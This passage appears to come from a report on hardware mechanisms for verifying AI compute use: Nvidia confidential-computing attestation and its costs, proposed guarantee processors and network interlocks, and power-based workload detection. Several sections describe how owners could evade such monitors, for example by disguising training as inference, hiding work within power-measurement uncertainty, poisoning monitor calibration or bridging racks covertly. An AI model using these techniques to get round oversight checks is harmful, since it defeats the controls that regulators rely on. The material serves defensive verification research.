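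Confidential mode also blocks the ways a server's administrator could look into the chip. In ordinary mode, an administrator can read and change the accelerator's memory and its control registers, which hold its settings. Gu and colleagues read the whole 16-megabyte register space of an H100 in both modes, taking about 4.2 million readings in each. In ordinary mode, 7.94 per cent of the readings were non-zero, compared with 0.02 per cent (1,042 locations) in confidential mode.

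During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each accelerator and issues a certificate for it. The accelerator combines this key with hashes of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign its attestation report. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, and lists the driver and firmware versions.

A verifier, which can run inside the virtual machine, checks the report. It first follows a chain of five certificates from the chip up to its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate, and checks with an Nvidia online service whether Nvidia has revoked any of them. It then checks the signature on the report, downloads Nvidia's signed list of correct hashes for those versions, and compares them with the hashes in the report. If any hash differs, the accelerator fails the check. If everything matches,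 the user can switch the accelerator to a "ready" state and start work.

The weights should not leave the virtual machine until then. The accelerator cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts the weights and puts them in a staging buffer, which is ordinary memory that the host can also read. The accelerator copies the encrypted data, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. According to Nvidia, programs and commands for the accelerator travel the same way, encrypted and signed. Results come back through the buffer too. Between transfers, the accelerator computes on unencrypted data.

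### What each generation protects

Confidential computing arrived with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) point out that the H100 does not encrypt its high-bandwidth memory or protect NVLink traffic between accelerators. They write that Blackwell, the next generation, fixes both problems, but they could not test this because no cloud provider was then offering the Blackwell B100 in confidential mode.

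The claim about NVLink is correct. At first, Nvidia's software supported only one confidential H100 per virtual machine. Nvidia later added a mode called Protected PCIe for servers with eight accelerators. Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* restrict it to air-cooled servers in which a single virtual machine receives all eight accelerators and the four switches that connect them. Nvidia says the attestation also covers the switches. Data between the accelerators still travels unencrypted, and Gu and colleagues cite an Nvidia presentation that attributes this choice to performance. According to an answer to *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* on Nvidia's developer forum, the Hopper mode does lack NVLink encryption, but Blackwell has dedicated circuits that encrypt the links at close to full speed.

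The evidence for memory encryption is much weaker. The H100 leaves data unencrypted while the chip uses it and relies on a barrier around the protected region to keep outsiders out. For Blackwell, the most detailed independent account is contradictory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states in its introduction that data stay encrypted in GPU memory, but lists only copies over PCIe, the command channel and NVLink as encrypted. It is safer to treat Blackwell's memory encryption as unconfirmed. Unencrypted memory matters mainly if an attacker physically opens the chip's package, which Nvidia's threat model excludes.

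Gu and colleagues report that Hopper and Blackwell both still used staging buffers with version 590 of Nvidia's driver. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are working on "trusted I/O", which would let an attested accelerator read a virtual machine's private memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link, without a staging buffer. The first code supporting trusted I/O entered Linux in version 6.19, in February 2026.

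For Rubin, the newest generation, Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims confidential computing across a whole Vera Rubin NVL72 rack at "near-unencrypted performance". That would be hard to achieve, since VentureBeat puts the rack's total NVLink bandwidth at 260 terabytes per second, twice that of the comparable Blackwell rack. The claim comes from sales material, and none of the independent studies cited here tested a Rubin chip.

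| Generation | CPU to accelerator | Between accelerators | Accelerator memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Encrypted, through a staging buffer | NVLink unencrypted; one mode for eight-accelerator servers | Closed to outsiders but unencrypted |
| Blackwell | Encrypted, through a staging buffer | NVLink encrypted | Encryption unconfirmed |
| Rubin | Protected, according to Nvidia | Protected across a 72-accelerator rack, according to Nvidia | No independent test |

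A cluster of 10,000 accelerators would fill about 139 such racks, and confidential computing is least developed for traffic between servers. Network controllers normally read and write accelerator memory directly. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this on their Blackwell system, so data must pass through the CPUs at both ends. Chrapek and colleagues cite a maximum of 3 gigabytes per second (GB/s) between confidential H100 servers, compared with 40 GB/s without confidential mode. None of these studies measured a confidential training run spread over several servers.

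### What the protection costs

The accelerator's arithmetic runs at almost full speed in confidential mode because it works on unencrypted data. The slowdown occurs where commands and data enter or leave the chip. Asad and Grunseid measured it by running the same jobs with confidential mode on and off on a server with eight Blackwell B200s. They work at Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest in showing a small slowdown, but they also publish unfavourable results.

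Commands turn out to be more expensive than one might expect. Launching a single kernel took 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, because each launch has to cross the encrypted command channel. A language model writes its answer one token (roughly, a piece of a word) at a time, and each token can require many launches. With the model Qwen3.5-9B and a batch of eight sequences, the software issued about 185 launches per step:

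185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.27 milliseconds

That agrees with the measured slowdown, from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds per step. Throughput fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Encryption used hardly any processor time. Most of the loss is avoidable, since software can record a whole step and launch it with one command. In a synthetic test, this cut the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

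Bulk copies are slow because the CPU does the encryption on its side, and the current software uses only about one processor core per accelerator. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s in one test and 3.5 GB/s in another, compared with 51.6 GB/s in ordinary mode. At 10 GB/s, filling a B200's 183 GB of memory would take 18 seconds instead of less than four. A service that loads one model and keeps it there has this delay only once.

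A service that keeps changing models incurs the overhead of confidential computing with each change. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, switched one H100 between three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters during 20-minute runs. Throughput was 45 to 70 per cent higher without confidential mode, which means the mode reduced throughput by about 31 to 41 per cent. With a 40-second time limit, the confidential system completed 50 per cent of its requests in time, compared with 70 per cent for the ordinary system. With an 80-second limit, both completed over 90 per cent.

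The H100 loses less performance when a single model stays in memory, though the losses still vary. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B on a rented H100 and lost between 4.4 and 7.5 per cent of throughput, with smaller losses at larger batches and longer inputs. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found larger losses for Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They report gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent as a share of confidential performance, which equal losses of about 15 and 17.5 per cent of ordinary performance.

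Wang and colleagues also found that users waited 22 to 28 per cent longer for the first token. This increase probably reflects queueing more than encryption. Mistral received 10 requests per second in the test, although the same kind of server completed at most about 1.5 per second in a separate test. When requests arrive faster than a server can complete them, a backlog builds up, and it grows faster if the server is slightly slower. More usefully for operators, the confidential server reached its limit earlier with the larger model, at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40.

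The software that serves the model can affect the slowdown from confidential mode more than the chip does. When Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3-8B on one B200 with an unmodified version of SGLang, a popular serving program, confidential mode reduced speed by 34 to 39 per cent. SGLang normally copies each finished token back to the CPU while the accelerator starts on the next one, but in confidential mode the accelerator had to wait for the copy. With modified software that moves the copying to a separate worker, another model, Qwen2.5-72B, ran within 1 per cent of its ordinary speed in most tests, but 6.5 per cent slower in one with long inputs and outputs.

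When a job uses several accelerators, NVLink encryption adds overhead that software cannot remove. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, it reduced the bandwidth of direct copies between B200s by 11 to 18 per cent. For the operation that combines results from all accelerators, their table lists a loss of 10 per cent, but the bandwidths beside it, 185 and 156 GB/s, imply 16 per cent. How much this slows a job depends on how much of its time is spent on communication. MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters spread over eight accelerators, lost 14.4 per cent when it wrote answers of 256 tokens. With 2,048 tokens, the loss in single runs ranged from about 1 to 5 per cent, so Asad and Grunseid repeated that test five times in each of two sessions and got 3.6 and 2.8 per cent.

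| Study | Chips | Job | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100 | Llama 2 7B, various batch and input sizes | 4.4–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | 1 H100 | Switching between three 7–8B models | 31–41% |
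| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, 16–64 simultaneous requests, unmodified software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, up to 32 simultaneous requests, modified software | under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 simultaneous requests, long answers | about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Training a 41-billion-parameter model | 12% |

Nvidia likewise reports minimal overheads on Blackwell in its own tests of Qwen 3.5 on SGLang. Confidential mode slows training more, because the accelerators exchange results at every step. The 12 per cent in the table is for training with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, which shorten the calculations but not the communication, each step took 24 per cent longer in confidential mode. At 12 per cent, the owner of a cluster of 10,000 accelerators would lose the output of 1,200 of them, and slower links between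 servers could increase the loss.

### What attestation proves

A successful check shows only that a genuine Nvidia accelerator, whose certificates Nvidia has not revoked, is running firmware and a driver that match Nvidia's published hashes. The accelerator's report does not identify the developer's program. For that, the verifier needs the CPU's attestation, which covers the software the virtual machine loaded at launch.

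Even then, a hash identifies software without showing whether it is safe, so a program with a serious flaw can still pass attestation. If an inspector has already studied a training program and found that it stops at an agreed limit, a matching hash is good evidence that the same program is running now. The hash of a program nobody has studied shows only that the program is unfamiliar. The launch measurement may also miss later changes. For example, if the approved software includes an interpreter for the programming language Python, the owner could run any script after launch without changing the measurement.

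For these reasons, an authoriser would want to approve a small, restricted program that accepts only certain kinds of work and keeps a record of it. The authoriser would also have to decide which settings to insist on, because a label such as "confidential" does not guarantee that every protection is switched on. Wang and colleagues, for example, ran their confidential virtual machine with Secure Boot disabled, and state that they make no claim about how complete its security was.

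The larger limitation is that the owner can turn confidential mode off. The mode is a setting stored on the accelerator's board, and a change takes effect at the next reset. In the measurements above, chips ran faster without it. Nvidia could make a chip fail verification by revoking its certificate, but the chip could still compute. Attestation can therefore show that an approved job ran on a machine, but it cannot rule out that other jobs ran there too.

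### Releasing a key to an approved machine

Attestation becomes a form of control when a job needs something that the machine's owner does not have. The usual example is the key to an encrypted model. The developer encrypts the weights before sending them to the cloud company and leaves the key with a key server, a program that releases keys only if set conditions are met, including that the hashes of the virtual machine and the accelerator's firmware match acceptable values.

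When the virtual machine starts, it collects the attestation reports from the CPU and the accelerator and sends them to the key server with its request. If both reports meet the conditions, the server sends the key through an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator through the staging buffer. The cloud company stores and transports the model but never holds a readable copy. If its administrators change the measured software, the reports no longer meet the conditions and the server does not send the key.

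Nvidia published a design of this kind in March 2026. According to *NVIDIA Releases Zero-Trust AI Factory Reference Architecture* (2026), it combines confidential CPUs with Hopper and Blackwell accelerators and releases the model's key after a joint attestation. The open-source tool Kata Containers runs each workload in its own hardware-isolated virtual machine, so the developer does not have to trust the server's main operating system. Nvidia's partners included Red Hat, Intel, Anjuna Security and Fortanix.

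This blueprint for operators does not show that a leading AI laboratory protects its own weights this way. The hardware is available, since Chrapek and colleagues list both Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as offering confidential H100s in 2025, but adoption seems slower. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what AI security most needed. Using confidential computing to protect weights, code and data ranked fourth in importance, which suggests they saw it as work still to do.

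The check need not slow the job down. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a system that adds its own attestation to a confidential virtual machine with an H200 accelerator. In tests, Llama 3.1 8B ran no slower with this addition than in the same confidential setup without it, because the system did not interfere once the model was running.

An authoriser, such as a regulator, could use the same arrangement. It might hold one of two keys to a powerful model and release it only to machines running a serving program it had examined. It could release the key to a single batch of inputs in the same way, so that permission covered one piece of work. This would need no new chips, a considerable advantage over embedded locks.

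It would cover far fewer cases, however. A company that trains a new model on its own data already has everything it needs, so a key server has nothing to withhold from it. The same is true of anyone who downloads an open-weight model. Key release works best between parties that each hold something the other wants, such as a developer with a model and a cloud company with accelerators. Governing an owner who needs nothing from anyone would require the chip itself to block unapproved work, which is the purpose of an interlock.

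A released key is also hard to revoke. Once the virtual machine has decrypted the weights, it can keep using them until it shuts down. The approved program could request a new key every few days and erase the weights if it did not get one, like the dead man's switch of an operating licence. But this relies heavily on the program being secure. If a flaw let the owner copy the decrypted weights out of the virtual machine, refusing new keys would not stop the owner from running the copy with confidential mode switched off.

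### Weaknesses and closed parts

Gu and colleagues also tested whether data stay protected between the virtual machine and the accelerator. They identified six separate paths, each with its own format and protection. On most of them, Nvidia encrypts the main contents but leaves some surrounding information, including queue positions and signals that a task has finished, exposed in the staging buffer, where the host's administrator can see it. The time some transfers take also reveals something about their size.

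Gu and colleagues do not report recovering any weights or user data. The exposed information might let an administrator infer what a program is doing and, on some paths, interfere with the order of commands or with the completion signals. Signatures and encryption still prevent the administrator from rewriting the commands. The researchers recommend encrypting the remaining information and making the timing more uniform. They reported their findings to Nvidia before publication.

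A regulator may not care if a cluster's owner learns the size of its own transfers. But if the owner could make the accelerator skip or repeat commands, the software's record of a job might no longer match what the chip did. Gu and colleagues describe the possible loss of integrity as partial, and nobody has shown that it would be enough to falsify a record of a training run. They tested a single H100 with older drivers, so the results don't establish how Blackwell or Rubin would perform.

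Attackers can also get in through the CPU. The virtual machine holds the data before they reach the accelerator and has full rights to configure it, so anyone who breaks into the virtual machine also defeats the accelerator's protection. Gu and colleagues cite twelve studies that found flaws in AMD's and Intel's systems, many of which require firmware updates. A key server should therefore refuse machines with outdated CPU firmware, even if the accelerator's report shows no problems. Nvidia's threat model also excludes denial of service and the sophisticated physical attacks that a cluster's owner could attempt.

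Much of the system remains closed to outside review. Nvidia has published the source code of its kernel driver and its attestation tools, but not the firmware of the accelerator's internal processors. It is unclear even which of those processors handles attestation, because an Nvidia talk and the company's patents give different answers. Nvidia has not documented the 1,042 register locations that still return values in confidential mode, so outsiders cannot tell whether all of them are harmless.

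The most important closed part is CUDA, the Nvidia software through which programs send work to the accelerator. Weights, training data and kernels all pass through it. Gu and colleagues could see which keys CUDA requested but not how it used them, and they marked the security of this path as unknown. A government relying on attestation for a treaty would at present have to trust Nvidia's assurance that the path is secure.

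## The guarantee processor and what it can see

With confidential computing, the company that makes the accelerator also writes the code that measures it and signs its attestation, and Nvidia keeps much of that code closed. A guarantee processor would take over the checking. It would be a small, separate processor with a published design, and it could observe and block the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne intend it to work even if nobody trusts the accelerator. This matters most for treaties, under which one country's chips may run in another's data centres.

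The processor would also keep sensitive details on the device. It would check a job's data locally and sign a certificate confirming, for instance, that training used less than an agreed number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure. The owner could then decide whether to show the certificate to an auditor, who would not need to see the model or its code.

### What the processor has to do

The processor has to run general-purpose programs, because the rules may change after installation, and it has to be fast. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match one of the 192 streaming multiprocessors that do the arithmetic in a Blackwell accelerator. It could then recalculate up to about half a per cent of the accelerator's results, chosen at random, and compare the answers. If the accelerator did something other than the declared calculation, a mismatch would sooner or later appear. The security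 chips in ordinary servers have far less computing power, but Petrie and Aarne think a processor weaker than one streaming multiprocessor might be workable.

The processor needs a clock that the owner cannot stop or set back, so that it can enforce time-based rules such as operating licences that expire on a fixed date. It also needs a reliable source of random numbers, memory for months of logs, and a way to check signatures on updates, preferably using a method that a quantum computer could not break. Its encryption circuits must not leak keys through their timing or power consumption.

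### Four ways to add it

Engineers could build the processor into the accelerator's chip or circuit board, add it to finished machines, or implement its functions in existing firmware or ordinary software. Deeper integration generally improves security and access to data but makes the project more dependent on the accelerator's maker.

| Route | Security against the owner | Access to data | Dependence on the maker |
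|---|---|---|---|
| Built into the chip or board | Best, because signals can stay inside the chip | Potentially everything | High, and only for new designs |
| Retrofitted | Depends on the enclosure, since an owner might detach the part | Memory over PCIe, or traffic through a replaced network controller | Lower |
| Firmware | Depends on secure boot | Wide, if the firmware runs on the accelerator itself | High, because a manufacturer must sign the code |
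| Software | Weakest, because the owner can load something else | Whatever the host CPU handles | Low, where confidential computing is available |

A guarantee processor on the same die as the accelerator is hard to bypass, because an attacker would have to alter signals that never leave the chip. The factory prints both with the same mask, so nobody can divert accelerators before they get their guarantee processors. But outsiders would struggle to inspect the guarantee processor if its circuits were scattered through a proprietary chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping it in a separate block, whose design the maker could publish while keeping the rest secret. An on-die processor can't be added to accelerators already in data centres.

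A retrofitted processor could go into a spare PCIe slot. Each compute tray of an NVL72 has eight slots for storage drives, and operators may not use them all. Nvidia supports direct memory access, which lets another company's device read the accelerator's memory. Nvidia's confidential mode blocks that access, so for now an owner would have to choose between that mode and this kind of guarantee processor. A device in a spare slot also has no obvious way to stop a job, because the accelerator's data does not pass through it.

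The Datacenter Secure Control Module, the plug-in board that manages the server, would be relatively easy to replace and already receives information such as power use. But it too is off the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

The processors needed for the firmware route already exist. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores in each accelerator, and the GPU System Processor can access everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. But auditors would again have to judge code running on a closed chip, and only Nvidia could sign that code.

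Software is the quickest option. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were developing systems to document how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's approach, hardware keys in the CPU and accelerator sign a record of the software present at the start and a temporary key, which then signs all code and data loaded later. An auditor with the full logs can then confirm what ran, but the owner can still run other software without recording it.

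Petrie and Aarne propose closing that gap with a firmware licence, which the authoriser would renew only after auditors received satisfactory records of the chip's work. This would enforce rules without new hardware, but an owner could escape them by defeating either the firmware or the protected environment.

### How far to trust each source of data

The accelerator's memory is the richest source of information. It holds the weights and intermediate results, so a guarantee processor could use it to check claims about a model's structure or to take snapshots for a later audit. How far those readings can be trusted depends on where the processor is located. Data read over PCIe passes through several components, and a sophisticated owner might replace it with false data on the way. A processor inside the memory would avoid that route. Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to add computing ability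 to high-bandwidth memory for efficiency, and Petrie and Aarne consider this a promising future location for the guarantee processor.

Instructions show what the host told the accelerator to do. A log of kernels is compact, at perhaps 10 kilobytes per second per accelerator, and describes the computation directly. It is reliable evidence only if the accelerator follows its instructions. If the accelerator is not trusted to do so, the guarantee processor has to recompute samples of the results.

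Network traffic shows how accelerators combine their work but reveals little about work that stays within one accelerator. When the guarantee processors at both ends encrypt and authenticate the data, an attacker between them cannot replace it unnoticed.

Performance counters record the accelerator's own activity, such as operations performed and memory accesses, and would give a FLOP total almost directly. On today's machines, software under the owner's control reads them. As Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out, the owner could invent the figures, or replay readings from an authorised job while a hidden one runs. Trustworthy counters would need tamper-resistant connections and attested monitoring firmware, which do not yet exist, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

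If the meter is independent, the owner cannot easily falsify power consumption without physical changes. The sensors built into accelerators are a poor substitute for such a meter. *PowerSensor3* (2025), a paper on an open-source power meter, notes that they often lack the necessary accuracy and time resolution. Petrie and Aarne would use power measurements mainly to cross-check other sources.

### What power measurements have shown

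An early flexHEG prototype takes high-resolution power measurements. Petrie and Aarne mention the prototype but give no results, so the best evidence comes from later experiments with similar equipment.

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier separated training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen. Training stood out mainly because power dips briefly when the accelerator updates the weights.

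They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. A classifier tested on each disguise after training on the others caught three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. It caught the hardest, which scatters small weight updates among ordinary inference, in only 48 to 88 per cent of cases. Adding a check for the power dip raised this to at least 98 per cent. Whether or not they were caught, the disguises slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent.

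The type of work is easier to recognise than the amount. Kimpson and colleagues begin with a simple relation:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

A meter measures only the total. The owner influences everything on the right-hand side, because the energy per operation varies with the chip's voltage, the number format and even the values it multiplies. The owner can therefore run the declared job as economically as possible and spend the saved energy on hidden work, up to this limit:

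hidden operations = (declared operations × uncertainty in energy per operation + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared job leaves free. From measurements on Nvidia A100s, Kimpson and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster format. This bound is cautious because it combines extremes that may never occur together, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy could still hide at least 41 per cent. The bound fell to 5.9 per cent under the strictest extra conditions, which include letting the inspector rerun the declared work at the same operating point.

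These results support using a guarantee processor rather than a power meter alone. Reliable readings of the chip's clock and voltage would narrow the range of energy costs that an owner could exploit, and a processor inside the enclosure is well placed to take them.

Calibration is another weak point. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson trained a monitor only on recordings of permitted work, so that anything unfamiliar would trigger an alarm. On one H200 running a small model, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training that alternated with permitted inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

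Kimpson then contaminated the recordings used to set the alarm threshold by adding 18 five-second stretches of training to 340 stretches of permitted work. The monitor then completely missed one form of hidden training, without any sign of a fault. Inspectors therefore need to supervise any stage in which a guarantee processor learns what normal work looks like on the owner's machine, and test the monitor afterwards with known examples of forbidden work.

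### The interlock and the network controller

An observer beside the data path can receive false readings and may be unable to intervene. An interlock avoids both problems because everything entering or leaving the accelerator passes through it. Its designers can also treat the accelerator as a black box, so they need few details from the chip's maker and can adapt the interlock to other accelerators more easily.

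Petrie and Aarne list four places for an interlock: in a block on the accelerator's die, in a small separate chip beside it, in the high-bandwidth memory, or in an external relay or switch. An interlock closer to the arithmetic must handle more data and add less delay.

They favour the network interface controller (NIC), which connects a server to the accelerators in other racks. Modern NICs contain programmable processors and encryption circuits, and they can read accelerator memory directly. They are also simpler than CPUs, which leaves fewer places for flaws. Most importantly, a company other than the accelerator's maker can supply them. Amazon fits its own NICs in its NVL72 systems, and its Nitro cards already use the NIC's position to isolate customers' virtual machines from one another.

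Suppose two accelerators in different racks are training a model together. The first calculates corrections to the weights and passes them to its NIC, which holds them briefly in a buffer. The guarantee processor reads a sample of them, measures how much data is leaving, and checks that the destination belongs to the permitted cluster. A circuit in the NIC then encrypts the data with a key that the guarantee processor controls.

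The data crosses the network encrypted. At the other end, a second guarantee processor verifies that nobody has altered it, and the receiving NIC decrypts it for its accelerator. If either processor does not supply the key, the transfer fails. Some network switches add up results from many accelerators as the data passes through. They would have to decrypt the data first, so they would need guarantee processors too.

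Nvidia's ConnectX-8 network card handles up to 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes that anyone recording traffic at such rates would have to select random samples or analyse the data as it passes.

Petrie and Aarne would give the guarantee processor access to the buffer and control over encryption, and leave the rest of the networking to the NIC. The sensitive part could then stay small even as networks get faster. The largest cloud companies are a greater obstacle because they already have their own hardware and protocols for managing and encrypting traffic, which would be costly to replace.

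This interlock still appears to be only a design. El-Hadedy's FPGA gate, described earlier, showed that a small device can hold back unapproved jobs, but it controlled a much smaller accelerator and did not handle traffic between racks.

### What the network controller misses

An accelerator receives programs from the CPU, and its training data usually arrives over the frontend network. A guarantee processor on the backend NIC can inspect neither unless it also reads the accelerator's memory.

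The interlock also does not cover traffic over NVLink, which on an H100 has nine times the capacity of a ConnectX-8. The 72 accelerators in one rack can exchange all their results over NVLink. A job confined to a single rack might therefore produce almost no traffic for the interlock to inspect, and withholding network keys would not stop it. An interlock in this position can limit how many racks work together, which is useful for controlling the largest training runs, but it cannot turn individual accelerators on or off.

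Owners might also join racks through hidden bridge devices, which Petrie and Aarne mention as a way to combine supposedly separate clusters. The frontend network could serve the same purpose, though probably more slowly, so the rules would have to cover it too.

Direct memory access would let the NIC read the server's memory, but those readings could again be false. Petrie and Aarne leave open how hard it would be to falsify the record of a whole job if the owner could fake memory reads but not network traffic. Alternatively, the secure enclosure could surround the whole rack, with interlocks on every cable that leaves it. The processors still could not observe the NVLink traffic, but they could control everything that entered or left the rack.

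### What encryption costs

Petrie and Aarne's figure of 75 operations per byte comes from the structure of the encryption method. AES-256 processes data in 14 rounds of about four operations each, which they round down to 50 per byte. Authentication adds about half as much again. As the opening section described, this puts the cost of encrypting an H100's NVLink traffic at about 3 per cent of its computing power. The same calculation for a ConnectX-8 at full speed gives:

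100 × 10⁹ × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.4 per cent

The comparison is loose because the H100 figure counts multiplications and additions in circuits that cannot carry out all the steps of AES. The percentages therefore indicate roughly how much extra circuitry and energy encryption might need. Petrie and Aarne would ideally give the interlock a dedicated encryption engine, which could handle high data rates with minimal delay.

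Before the data arrives, such an engine can prepare the secret sequence that will hide it. The engine can then combine the two almost instantly and send the authentication tag afterwards. Existing systems lose more performance than expected from the arithmetic, as Asad and Grunseid found when they measured encrypted NVLink.

For an interlock too weak to process everything, Petrie and Aarne suggest authenticating only a random selection of data blocks. Every block would carry a tag, but most tags would be dummies, and an attacker could not tell which were real. If the receiver checked one block in 1,000 on average, someone who altered a single block would escape detection 99.9 per cent of the time. Someone who altered 3,000 would escape only about 5 per cent of the time:

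0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Random checks are therefore effective against large-scale falsification but not against a single crucial change, such as an understated FLOP count. Petrie and Aarne propose always authenticating blocks that carry such crucial information. The data would also travel unencrypted, so the method does not keep it secret.

### Checking for hidden functions

The guarantee processor would have access to an owner's most valuable data and could stop the owner's machines. Owners would want proof that it contains no hidden means of spying or sabotage, and the authoriser would want proof that nobody can secretly use it to get around the rules.

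The obvious starting point is an open design for a hardware root of trust, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. The company zeroRISC has worked on secure boot for OpenTitan that would resist attacks by quantum computers. Designs like these could handle keys, signatures and start-up, but engineers would have to add much more computing power before the processor could recalculate an accelerator's results. Unlike these open designs, the Intel Management Engine, a comparable processor on many Intel CPUs, is closed and deliberately obscure.

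Publishing a design does not prove that the factory followed it. Petrie and Aarne propose choosing finished processors at random, scanning them, and comparing the scans with the design. If 1 per cent of the processors had been altered, a random sample of 300 would include at least one altered processor about 95 per cent of the time. The inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration, and some hardware Trojans (malicious changes to a circuit) affect only the chemical treatment of the silicon and leave the visible layout unchanged.

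*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single checking technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. Designers may buy circuit blocks that already contain malicious functions, or someone may swap the silicon during packaging. An update after installation cannot repair these flaws.

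Language models may make it easier to examine the design. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and Alam, 2026) surveys their use in identifying threats and planning security tests, with an open-source Nvidia accelerator design as its case study. It concludes that these tools can speed up the work considerably, but that engineers still need simulation and formal reasoning to support the results.

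FPGAs offer another way to limit what a dishonest manufacturer can do. Their regular structure may make physical irregularities easier to find, and the parties can publish the configuration that turns the blank chip into a guarantee processor. The parties can also choose among many equivalent configurations, so a manufacturer would not know in advance which part of the chip would hold which function and would find it much harder to plant a useful Trojan.

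Petrie and Aarne also propose installing three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, giving them the same instructions, and following the majority when they disagree. One compromised processor could then not approve a forbidden job by itself. Voting would not help if all three shared a flawed open design, and it would not stop one processor from leaking data it had legitimately received. Petrie and Aarne also warn that each additional processor may give an attacker another opportunity for sabotage.

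Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that avoids the need for a processor both sides trust. The gateway, which nobody has yet built, would stand between a data centre and the outside world and record hashes of all traffic in both directions. Passive optical splitters would let the owner see everything the inspector receives, and both sides would contribute to any random numbers the device needs. The inspector could later pick hashes at random and require the owner to account for the data behind them, which would go to a protected facility for checking. If the owner had misreported 0.1 per cent of the records, 3,200 such challenges would give the inspector a 96 per cent chance of detecting it.

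Unlike the guarantee processor, the gateway cannot observe the accelerator or block a job. A forbidden training run could therefore finish inside the data centre, but the owner would then have to get the model out without leaving a suspicious record.

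## Working out what a workload is

Even if a guarantee processor had a complete and accurate record of one accelerator's activity, the record would consist mostly of matrix multiplications. Laws and treaties deal with properties such as whether a job is training, how large a model is, or how much total computation has gone into it. These are properties of long sequences of operations rather than of any single multiplication, and the sequences may extend over thousands of accelerators and several months.

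Training and inference both start with a forward pass, in which the accelerator multiplies the input by the model's weights, layer by layer. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. An update then writes the new weights to memory. The backward pass also consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and it counts as training only because its results change weights that later steps use. To recognise training, a processor has to trace data from one operation to the next, or guess from side effects such as power consumption.

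Petrie and Aarne describe four approaches, which differ in how much the developer has to reveal or change.

| Approach | Input | Output | Privacy cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs and later audit | Memory snapshots, code and data | An auditor's judgement | High | Missing a well-disguised violation |
| Automatic scanning | Power, memory use, network traffic and similar measurements | A category with a probability | Low | False alarms and missed training |
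| Declared compute graph | The developer's description of each operation, and samples of the results | An exact answer about the declared work | Low, if the check stays on the device | Missing work that nobody declared |
| Restricted framework | A program written with approved functions | The job runs or does not | Low | Blocking legitimate work |

### Logs and later audits

At random moments, the guarantee processor computes a hash of the accelerator's memory and stores it securely, while the developer keeps the full snapshot. In a later audit, the developer hands over the snapshots with the code and input data. The auditor checks that the snapshots match the stored hashes, and that running the code on the data leads from one snapshot to the next. The developer cannot predict when snapshots will be taken or change them afterwards, so a false account of the computation would have to fit every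 snapshot. Petrie and Aarne take this method from a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit.

Auditors who read the logs can ask questions that nobody thought of when the job ran, but they also see the model, the code and the data. Skilled engineers may also need a long time to check that a workload hides no violation, particularly if developers use different architectures. To protect secrets, developers could keep the logs on site and open them only after an incident, as with an aircraft's flight recorder, or regulators could receive them after a fixed delay. Either way, a violation would be discovered only after the model was finished, so logs suit verification better than enforcement.

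### Automatic scanning

A scanner classifies workloads that the developer has neither changed nor described. It measures the accelerator briefly and converts the measurements into statistical features, such as how regularly the power draw rises and falls. It then compares these features with those of known examples.

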